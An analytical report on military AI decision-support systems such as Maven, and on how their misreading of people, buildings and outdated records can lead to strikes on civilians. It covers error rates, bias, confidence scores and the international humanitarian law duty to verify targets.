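# Misread context in military AI systems that only recommend

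## What a system that only recommends does, and who decides

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance data for possible targets, rank them and draft intelligence assessments. The officials and companies behind these programmes usually stress that the software only recommends and a human decides whether to strike. If a human must approve every strike, how much harm can result when the software misreads a person, place or situation?

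A wrong recommendation does harm only if somebody approves it, and it can then kill people who have no part in the war. The harm therefore depends on how many wrong recommendations the humans stop, and on what they know when a recommendation reaches them.

### Recommending and engaging

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes an assessment, a target or a plan, but leaves the decision to a person. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) group these systems by whether they organise and present past data, forecast, or recommend a course of action. Many systems do more than one of these. Militaries have used simpler versions for decades, for instance to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such programs always give the same output for the same input. The newer systems learn statistical patterns from large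 datasets, and their users often cannot trace how they produced a given output.

An autonomous weapon does more than recommend. US policy defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In *Frequently asked questions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists autonomous weapons and decision support separately among the military uses of AI that worry it, and names human over-reliance on the output as one of the risks of decision support.

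The US definitions draw the boundary by what the human does, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, so it can become very thin. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes an example from the data company Palantir in which software sends a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

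The rules for a system depend partly on whether it only recommends or can also act. The US Department of Defense requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it is unclear whether software that only makes recommendations counts as a weapon. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue in *Defining Autonomy* that the definition should cover any software that can itself select and engage targets, because a definition limited to the drone or missile leaves out the layer where the lethal decision is made.

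### One nomination through six phases

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides US targeting into a cycle of six phases. The US military's Joint Targeting School still teaches the same six (*Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus*, 2026). An invented case illustrates the division of labour. An aid agency has rented a warehouse on the edge of a town near the front. Trucks bring flour at night, because shelling closes the road by day, and guards stand at the gate.

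In phase 1, objectives and guidance, the commander wants to cut the enemy's ammunition supply and sets out what counts as a target. Software may simulate how the enemy would respond, but a human chooses the aim. That choice determines what analysts and their software look for.

The software contributes most in *phase 2, target development*. One model picks out heavy trucks in satellite images, another matches the night traffic to the pattern of earlier ammunition deliveries, and the system proposes the warehouse as an ammunition store. This proposal is a nomination, a possible target that goes forward for human approval. An analyst accepts it and opens a target folder for the intelligence, planning and legal information on the site.

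Several human checks follow. Staff can compare the site with the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as schools and hospitals. The commander can ask intelligence agencies to vet the nomination, or check that the folder describes the site's function correctly. A board then validates the nomination against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war.

Vetting is the check most likely to prevent a strike on the warehouse, but it is optional. The Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or of mixed civilian and military use, since vetting everything would overload the agencies. Nobody has a reason to request vetting for a site that looks like a plain ammunition store. Validation does not catch the mistake either, because lawyers who read "ammunition store" in the folder will correctly conclude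 that an ammunition store is a lawful target.

*Phase 3, capabilities analysis.* Software can rank the available aircraft and munitions, and planners choose among them. Trained staff estimate the likely harm to nearby civilians and their property. They may count the families across the street but leave out the men unloading flour, because those men are listed in the target folder as part of the enemy's supply service.

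Phase 4 is the commander's decision, which is usually what people have in mind when they say that "a human decides". The commander may approve, reject or modify a prioritised list of targets, which normally comes with a briefing that summarises the plan. The warehouse is one entry on that list.

In phase 5, planning and execution, the unit that gets the task plans the mission and must positively identify the target from its observable characteristics before it strikes. The crew can confirm that it has the right building, but from the air, pallets of flour under tarpaulin look much like pallets of shells.

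*Phase 6, combat assessment.* This phase includes battle damage assessment, a staged review of what the weapon hit and what effect it had. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, while analysts judge whether it worked and whether to recommend another. The Joint Chiefs also expect an assessment of collateral damage. But if analysts ask only whether the ammunition store is out of action, they will count a collapsed roof as a success regardless of the collateral damage.

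Several people, not the software, made the decisions in this story, and all of them relied on a description of the warehouse that the software had supplied in Phase 2. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work, so most of the judgement about what a site *is* comes well before the commander sees it.

The warehouse is a planned target, meaning that staff knew of it in advance and scheduled action against it. A fleeting target, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a target of opportunity, comes up during operations already under way, usually within the current 24-hour period. One of the flour trucks, driving towards the front in the dark, could become such a target. Crews and staff then work through a shorter sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). The same standards of diligence apply in principle, but the Joint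 Chiefs accept that staff may characterise such targets in less detail before the strike. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, and the approval process can be much shorter.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military now does much of this work with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform for combining intelligence, proposing targets and planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS gives the fullest public description in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and put a yellow box around them. A user selects one, then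 uses a software ranking to help compare the aircraft or other strike assets in the area by time, distance and fuel. The same user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same system. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, answer questions about documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

The map also outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The outlines protect only what has been entered in the register, so the warehouse gets no blue line if nobody has listed it as an aid store.

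Maven has spread fast. Every US combatant command used it by March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026), and it had more than 100,000 users by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026).

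In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS estimates is ten times what was possible before. CSIS also says the speed does not reduce analytical rigour, but its figures measure staffing and pace, not how often the nominations were right.

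### Seeing a thing and misreading it

A context misreading is a wrong reading of what a detected thing means. Five kinds matter for targeting.

- **Who a person is.** The US National Security Agency's Skynet programme reportedly scored people in Pakistan by their phone and travel records, in order to find couriers for terrorist groups. A reporter who travels constantly and calls militants for interviews could score like a courier.
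- **What a building is for.** The flour warehouse passes for an ammunition store.
- **Whether information is still current.** A barracks closed years ago, children now attend classes there, and the target database (the official record of sites and their military function) still has it as a barracks.
- **What a relationship means.** A man phones a militia commander every evening. He is the commander's brother, and their mother is ill.
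- **What someone intends.** Two men dig beside a road after dark. They could be laying a mine or mending a water pipe.

In all of these cases, the sensors correctly detected the trucks, the phone calls and the men with shovels. A detection failure is a different fault, such as when a model misses a tank under a camouflage net or mistakes a boulder for a vehicle. Sharper images and better-trained models reduce detection failures, but they help much less with the warehouse because the image doesn't show who rents it.

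Accurate detection does not ensure a correct recommendation. Frank Whitworth, as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, claimed that its models "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" (quoted by Nadibaidze and colleagues). Even if that holds in the field, a model can classify every truck correctly while the system that uses its output misjudges the warehouse. A reviewer, meaning anyone who checks a nomination before others act on it, has a similar problem, because looking at the same picture again will confirm that the trucks are there but not that the system is right about the warehouse.

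### The case for stopping at the recommendation

There are serious arguments for limiting the system to recommendations. Software can go through more data than any staff could read, and a person can add what the data lack, such as local knowledge, information from a call to the aid agency, or a sense that something is wrong. An error does little harm while it is only a proposal. Responsibility also stays with humans, who, as the ICRC stresses, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

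Software that gathers data could also give people more time for the questions that machines get wrong. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that before such tools analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Software might catch human mistakes as well. After a US missile strike killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that sources blamed human analysts for missing changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti judged that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Later reporting disputes that account of the strike, but the general point does not depend on it, because human-built target lists also contain misreadings.

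To check a recommendation properly, a reviewer needs information about the target that does not come from the data behind the recommendation. If three reviewers use separate sources and each catches half of all wrong recommendations, one wrong recommendation in eight gets past all three. If they all read the same folder, the second and third may catch nothing that the first missed, so as many as half could get through. A platform that gathers every feed on one screen is convenient, but it also makes it easy to check a recommendation only against the data that produced it.

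Checking a recommendation also requires time, because someone has to call the aid agency and somebody has to answer. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 doubted that people can keep up with AI targeting.

A reviewer with evidence and time still needs the skill to spot the error. That skill includes knowing how relief convoys operate in wartime and resisting automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that there is a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

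Finally, the reviewer must have the authority to refuse and be willing to use it. The commander formally has that authority, while an intelligence agency that doubts a target during vetting can only advise. Willingness is harder to guarantee. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target can make an entire list ineffective. This is sound planning advice, but it also gives commanders a reason to keep a doubtful target on the list. Nadibaidze and colleagues report a wider concern that human decision-makers may become "rubber stamps".

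### Compared with what?

Whether human approval reduces harm depends on whether it is compared with humans choosing targets without AI or with AI striking without human approval. A simple calculation shows how much the answers can differ. The number of wrong strikes equals the number of nominations, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong ones that review fails to stop. The catch rate is the share of wrong nominations that review stops. The figures below are invented and assume that reviewers never reject a correct nomination.

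| Arrangement | Nominations | Share wrong | Catch rate | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans without AI | 100 | 10% | 80% | 2 |
| AI with human approval | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 |
| AI without human approval | 1,000 | 5% | 0% | 50 |

In this example, human approval prevents 40 of the 50 wrong strikes that the AI alone would have caused. The force still carries out ten wrong strikes, compared with two before it used AI, even though the software's error rate is half that of the old staff and reviewers catch the same share of wrong nominations. To reduce wrong strikes to two again, reviewers would have to catch 96 percent of the wrong nominations while handling ten times the volume.

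The ranking changes when errors are counted per strike. About 1 percent of strikes are wrong under AI with human approval, against about 2 percent for humans alone. This rate is the better guide if the force would have hit all those targets anyway, only more slowly. The total number of wrong strikes matters more if the additional strikes happen only because of the software.

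## How a recommendation comes to misread a person, a place or a scene

In the hypothetical warehouse case, the software detected every truck correctly and still proposed the wrong target. Decision-support systems produce their proposals in three main ways. They label objects in images, score people by their likeness to known fighters, or merge records from several databases. Each method loses context at a different point, so a reviewer has to look for a different mistake in each. Chatbots that draft intelligence reports make further errors, such as inventing facts.

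### Labelling objects in images

To build an image-recognition model, people draw boxes around objects in thousands of pictures and give each object a name from a fixed list, such as "truck", "tank" or "person". A training program then adjusts the model until its boxes and names match theirs. For a new picture, the model returns boxes, each with a name and a score between 0 and 1, and the software displays those that score above a chosen threshold.

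Much of the context is lost before training begins. The list of labels has an entry for trucks but none for trucks that carry flour, and no labeller could add one, because the picture does not show the load.

More information can be lost when a model processes video. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a history of Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the project's first models, sent to US forces in Somalia in 2017, assessed each frame separately. A model might detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, so the labels flickered, and the analysts soon stopped using the software. Marking a person with a solid blob instead of a box can also hide whatever they have on their shoulder, which may or may not be a weapon.

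Newer systems also compare images over time. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), describes two uses that already work well: change detection, which compares a site with its usual appearance, and persistent monitoring, which follows vehicles or ships from place to place. Both restore some of the history that a single image lacks, but a relief operation changes a warehouse's appearance as much as an ammunition delivery does.

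More detailed labels help with some targets but not others. Pierson (2026) points out in *Sensing the Threat* that an analyst can often work with the label "tank", whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Either label identifies the object as military, since civilians do not drive tanks. No comparable label exists for a van or a warehouse, which looks the same whoever uses it.

### How often the labels are right

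The first Maven detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. In the most widely quoted figures, from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The training data came largely from deserts, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* notes that the success rate dropped in other surroundings.

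In a 2021 Air Force test, an experimental targeting model first worked with data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When staff gave it data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, though its confidence was 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called the model "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Collecting better data is harder for an air force than for a maker of driverless cars, because Russian or Chinese missiles are harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians are.

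The models have improved since these results. Pierson, whose account runs to January 2026, calls computer vision mature for detection and monitoring, and reports that analysts still treat it as only advisory even where it outperforms them. The remaining technical difficulty is keeping up with change. Opponents modify and disguise their equipment, so a model trained on a fixed dataset soon goes out of date, and US approval procedures tend to freeze a model at the moment of purchase. Retraining can be quick when the data exist. In early 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. US staff gathered new satellite images and had technology companies retrain the models overnight (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, 2026).

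Recent public evidence consists mostly of demonstrations and practitioners' estimates. In summer 2025 developers showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that their algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says that automatic target recognition on the US drones involved has not succeeded. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the NGA introduced formal evaluation criteria and a standard information sheet for its models, and had accredited two models by late 2025. Accreditation should weed out weak models, but outsiders cannot learn from it how often an approved model errs in the field.

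### A correctly detected van in Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press at the time. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most US surveillance was aimed at the hideout, but Project Maven's software detected the labourers' vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and blew off the right hand of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat.

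The American broadcaster NPR sued for the Pentagon's report on the strike and described it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). At 11:26 pm, troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had fought combatants moments before. The van turned towards the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead, and nobody tried to stop it as it drove another 165 metres. At 11:27 pm, an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, then hit it when it kept going. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

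A pilot took what looked like further explosions as a sign that the van carried weapons. The Pentagon later reported that it could not determine what had exploded. In a 2020 email, an official acknowledged that nobody had fired from the van, contrary to early reports.

The Pentagon concluded that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning fire. NPR found no evidence for this in the files beyond the troops' split-second assessment, and the investigators apparently never contacted Barakat. An advocacy group has receipts showing that he had been taking olives to the press in the days before. Shabibi reports that the Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but never released the results.

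Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software labelled the van hostile. The troops inferred that it was hostile from its position, direction and timing, which fitted an attacker and a man taking the shortest way home equally well. They also had reason to hurry, since even a slow van would have reached their colleagues within a minute. Maven had given them one more object to judge and no information about who was in it. It is unclear whether, without the software, they would have noticed the van in time to attack it.

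Some members of Project Maven draw a more hopeful lesson from other cases. During a raid in Somalia, a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. In 2021, a US drone strike carried out without Maven's help killed ten civilians in Kabul. Kraus recounts that one team member argued that earlier use of AI on drone video would have saved them. Better detection could warn a crew that a child has walked into a courtyard. But US forces in Kabul had also mistaken an aid worker loading water containers for a bomber loading explosives, and a model that correctly labelled the man, the car and the containers would not have corrected that mistake.

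### Scoring people by likeness

A picture does not show whether someone belongs to an armed group, so a system that looks for fighters needs other data. Developers start with a list of men whom an intelligence service believes to be fighters. They collect data on each man, such as phone contacts, journeys and addresses, and train a model to distinguish these men from the rest of the population. The model then scores everyone on how closely they resemble the men on the list, and staff choose the score above which a man counts as a possible target. Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza, is the best-known system of this type.

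Much context is already missing from the input. A phone record holds the numbers, time and length of a call, but not what was said, so a militia commander's brother who calls only to ask after their mother looks like a deputy calling for orders.

The labels are also less reliable than those for images. Anyone who doubts the label "truck" can check the picture, but the label "fighter" is itself an intelligence judgement and sometimes a guess. Bode and Bhila (2024) warn in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* that the traits marking a terrorist suspect in such data can contain racial and religious stereotypes, for example that a devout Muslim is an extremist. The comparison group is also uncertain, because it includes fighters whom nobody has identified.

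Testing the model against the same list does not expose wrong labels. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people listed as fighters are really police officers and porters, and the model flags 900 of the 1,000, including all 100 of these civilians. The developers will report that it finds 90 percent of fighters, which is close to the true rate of 89 percent (800 of 900). But the model has learned to treat police officers and porters as fighters, and the test counts all 100 errors as successes.

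### What "10 percent error" can mean

Even if every label is correct, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, because fighters are a small minority. In an invented example, a territory has 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A system flags 90 percent of the fighters, or 27,000 men, but also mistakenly flags some of the other 470,000.

| Share of non-fighters the system flags | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
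|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27,000 | 4,700 | 85% |
| 5% | 27,000 | 23,500 | 53% |
| 10% | 27,000 | 47,000 | 36% |

A rise from 1 to 5 percent adds 18,800 wrong flags because there are almost 16 non-fighters for every fighter. Staff can reduce wrong flags by requiring a higher score, but they will then miss more fighters. A commander who is short of targets has a reason to accept a lower score.

A "10 percent error" for this system could mean different things. If the system misses 10 percent of fighters, that is true of every row in the table and doesn't measure the danger to civilians. If 10 percent of the flagged men are not fighters, about 3,000 men are wrongly on the list. If the system flags 10 percent of non-fighters, the number is 47,000. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because a program that never flagged anyone would classify 94 percent of the men correctly.

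The share of correct flags also changes from place to place. Suppose the neighbouring territory has 500,000 men too, but only 5,000 fighters. The system still flags 90 percent of fighters and 1 percent of everyone else, which gives 4,500 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones. A reviewer who trusted the system in the first territory, where 85 percent of flags were correct, would now have a list on which just over half the men are not fighters.

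The Pentagon's 60 percent figure for Maven is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that Maven missed 40 percent of the objects or that 40 percent of its labels were wrong. Missed objects mainly endanger a force's own troops, while wrong labels can endanger anyone near the object. To estimate how many wrong flags will reach them, reviewers need to know what share of flags are wrong in the place and period they are working in.

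### Merging records

Merging databases can present an old judgement as a current fact, even though it requires no guess about what an image shows or whom a man resembles. A typical record holds a location, a category and a date. The software finds records that seem to concern the same place or person, combines them into one entry and puts a symbol on the map. If an analyst noted that the identification was tentative and the merged entry has no field for that note, the note is lost. The software can also match records wrongly, for instance when a phone number passes to a new owner and it attaches the previous owner's history to that person.

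Copying can make an outdated record look more reliable, as with the former barracks that is now a school. An analyst enters the building in the target database as a barracks in 2012, and the soldiers leave in 2016. In 2019 another agency copies the record into its own system, which stamps it with the date of the copy. When a platform merges the two records in 2026, the screen shows two agencies in agreement and an update from 2019, although nobody has checked the building since 2012.

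An outdated record reportedly led to the 2026 strike on the school in Minab. Merging data can also help find such mistakes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope software will compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a human. This would work for the school if the public map lists it and someone has time to investigate the mismatch.

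### Pre-existing, technical and emergent bias

Wrong recommendations affect some groups in a population more than others. Bode and Bhila classify bias as pre-existing, technical or emergent, depending on how a system comes to disadvantage particular groups.

Pre-existing bias comes from the attitudes and practices of the institutions that produce the data. An average error rate can hide this bias. In the invented territory, a system that flags 1 percent of non-fighters makes 4,700 mistakes. Perhaps 20,000 of the non-fighters are police officers, ambulance drivers and others whose calls and movements resemble those of fighters. If 3,000 of the mistakes involve these people, the system flags 15 percent of them and only about 0.4 percent of other non-fighters.

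Technical bias arises from the limits of the method. Models recognise a category less well when the training data contain few examples of it, a problem known as class imbalance. A dataset with thousands of military convoys and a dozen relief convoys will probably produce a model that is poor at recognising relief convoys. Developers can add rare or artificial examples, but Bode and Bhila note that suitable data are lacking for many military decisions. Categories can also be too coarse for the situation. The origin of the data matters as well. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

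Emergent bias appears only when people use the system. It includes automation bias, and it can grow through feedback. Suppose fighters are equally common in two districts, but staff watch one three times as closely and so find roughly three times as many fighters there. A model retrained on these records will give that district's residents higher scores, which will attract still more surveillance. Reviews after a strike could break this loop, but if staff record everyone who died as a fighter, the next model will be trained on civilians mislabelled as fighters.

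A developer can therefore remove technical bias before delivery and still find the system biased a year later. Checking for emergent bias requires data from actual use, including cases where the system was wrong.

### What a confidence score measures

Many models attach a confidence score to each result. A score of 0.97 for "truck" means the image fits that category far better than the others on the model's list. If the model is well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 objects with this score are trucks, provided the new images resemble those in the test. In Simpson's example, the viewing angle changed and the model's confidence no longer matched its accuracy.

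Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.97 applies only to the label "truck". When it appears on a screen beside a nomination for an "ammunition store", a hurried reviewer may read it as a 97 percent chance that the building holds ammunition. A reviewer may similarly mistake a person's 90 percent likeness to the men on a list for a 90 percent chance that the person is a fighter. Pierson reports that US intelligence has little doctrine on confidence scores, uncertainty, or how errors pass from a model into an analyst's product.

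Some systems do estimate a building's function directly, but they face a stricter limit. Two warehouses could have the same night traffic, guards and roof, though one is full of shells and the other is full of flour. If their data are identical, a model must give both the same score. If 70 percent of the warehouses with this pattern in its training data held ammunition, the best score it can give both is 0.7. If the training data came from a war without relief convoys, the score could be close to 1 for both. The model can tell the two buildings apart only if it has information that differs between them, such as the name on the lease.

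## What the person who approves a strike must verify

The name on the lease would show what the warehouse is for, but somebody has to look it up. International humanitarian law, the rules that govern how parties to a conflict fight, determines whether a commander must have this done before approving a strike. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever tools they use, and does not mention AI.

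### Verification, doubt, proportionality and cancellation

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires the person who approves a strike to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. An object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A warehouse of ammunition meets this test and a warehouse of flour for the town does not, so verification has to establish what is inside.

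Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Lawyers could dispute whether a rented warehouse qualifies. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. A 30 percent chance that the person is a civilian would surely count as substantial doubt, but a 2 percent chance is harder to classify.

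Even if a target has been verified, the rule of proportionality prohibits attacking it if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike that kills more civilians than anyone could have foreseen does not necessarily break the rule.

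These duties continue after approval. The attacker must cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If the aircrew sees families queuing at the warehouse with empty sacks, the aircrew cannot rely on the commander's approval to go ahead.

### The position of the United States and Israel

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Both must still verify their targets under customary law, which binds states through general practice that they accept as law. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) writes that the verification rule is likely customary, both in wars between states and in wars involving armed groups. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law also lists proportionality and the duty to cancel as customary rules.

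Customary law is less settled on what commanders must do when they doubt whether a target is military. For years the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contains a presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision reversed this and told commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. According to the ICRC's study, Israel holds that the presumption about objects applies only when the commander has significant doubt, not when there is only a slight possibility of error. American, Israeli and British commanders could therefore disagree about a borderline target nomination, but all three have to verify it.

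### What a machine's output counts for

A commander may use software to help verify a target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds broad agreement that the law lets people rely on automated tools for parts of a legal judgement, within limits. States have not agreed on what those limits are for AI advice.

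The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, proposes that nobody base a legal assessment on a system's output alone, and that users check the output against all other reasonably available intelligence. This is a recommendation, but it fits the treaty's wording well. If a call to the aid agency is feasible and could reveal the flour, a commander who looks only at the screen has not done everything feasible.

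Wolf describes two ways in which a human can catch a wrong nomination. In a plausibility test, the reviewer looks at the proposed target and some of the underlying data and asks whether the nomination looks right. Wolf thinks a reviewer is unlikely to be able to retrace the system's whole reasoning in the time available, so the test relies on judgement or even gut feeling. The other way is to check independent evidence that the system has not yet used. Such a check can still be nearly worthless. Staff using Lavender in Gaza reportedly checked only that the target was a man, which is weak evidence that he is a fighter. The warehouse would probably pass the plausibility test, but checking the lease would stop the nomination.

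The duty to verify starts well before a nomination reaches the commander. Wolf argues that it covers every stage at which a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians:

- deciding which groups or objects are lawful targets;
- choosing a method for sorting people or buildings into targets and others;
- choosing the features by which to sort them;
- doing the sorting, including the human check;
- identifying and locating the chosen target.

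Wolf supports this with a hypothetical factory. Staff carefully gather evidence that it is a military objective, but the commander orders the pilots to bomb from so high up that they cannot tell it from civilian factories nearby. If the duty to verify covered only gathering evidence, careless identification during the attack could lawfully undo that work. Legal writers likewise treat NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which it had mistaken for another building, as a failure of verification. On Wolf's reading, the officer who sets the score above which a man becomes a possible target also has a duty to verify, even if that officer never sees a nomination.

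Wolf's first practical demand is that the force measure how often its system flags civilians. Without that figure, nobody can judge whether a further safeguard is worth its drawbacks. For example, a better but slower set of features that halved the errors would remove 100 wrong nominations from every 1,000 if two in ten were wrong, but only five if one in 100 were wrong. If the error rate is extremely high and reviewers do not correct the errors, the attacks may be indiscriminate, which the law prohibits outright.

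### Could AI improve precautions?

Those who expect AI to help have a reasonable case. The ICRC suggests that well-designed systems could directly protect civilians by searching public sources for signs of their presence, following their movements and warning troops, or recognising protective emblems such as the red cross. Such systems could also help planners choose a weapon that does less damage nearby. Wolf sees no inherent reason why a method that uses AI must flag more civilians than humans alone would. If a force had a system that flagged fewer, the duty to do everything feasible would be an argument for using it.

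Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts such hopes with reports from Gaza, where using AI to speed up targeting may have encouraged reliance on unverified output. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, go further and dispute the common view that these systems merely assist. They argue, based on Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023, that software which identifies, selects and nominates targets can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

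Israel has replied to such criticism that its staff verify targets during the wider targeting process as they would without AI. If they do, and have independent evidence, the software's mistakes are much less dangerous. The dispute is therefore largely about what reviewers do in practice. The law permits the arrangement Israel describes, but a formal approval step does not prove that staff verified the target.

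### Does a faster tempo shrink what is feasible?

In the law of war, "feasible" means practicable or practically possible given the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. Wolf concludes that states may consider the military disadvantages of a precaution, including delay, the need for extra staff, danger to their own troops and the chance that a real target escapes. The duty to verify therefore differs from the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, which applies regardless of military disadvantage.

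An army that wants to strike hundreds of targets a day might argue that an hour's research on each nomination is not feasible because it would slow the whole campaign. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects that defence. A force that chose a method that leaves too little time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. This is an interpretation, because Article 57 does not expressly say it, but without some such limit a force could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software.

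Wolf's approach and that of Human Rights Watch are easier to reconcile once the commander works out what delaying a particular strike would risk. A truck that may be carrying shells to the front will arrive within the hour, and troops may die if the commander waits. The warehouse will still be there tomorrow, so delaying that strike by a day does military harm only if the enemy is likely to empty the store or use the ammunition in the meantime. A general wish to keep up the pace is a much weaker reason to hurry, especially if the force could assign more reviewers or send them fewer nominations. The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought.

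The law also judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done, and this standard may shift. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) warns that if very fast operations become normal, people may come to see brief checks as reasonable and more civilian deaths as honest mistakes, even though the legal duties remain the same. This concern is plausible, because an investigator who asks what other commanders do would then find that they too spend very little time on each target.

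### Can proportionality be a number?

*The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (Dorsey, 2025) traces how militaries have used numbers to estimate civilian harm, from the statistics of the Vietnam War to software that estimates how many people are likely to be near a target. The most controversial figure was the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a US commander needed higher-level approval. It was reportedly 30 in some operations and zero in others. The Pentagon had dropped the concept from its doctrine by 2018.

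The cut-off determined who had to decide, and its designers did not intend it to measure how many deaths the law allowed. Dorsey argues that it still influenced the legal judgement through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. A commander with a limit of 30 may see an estimate of 12 deaths as low, even if the target is a single lookout and 12 deaths would be excessive. An AI system that shows an expected death toll next to each nominated target could have the same effect.

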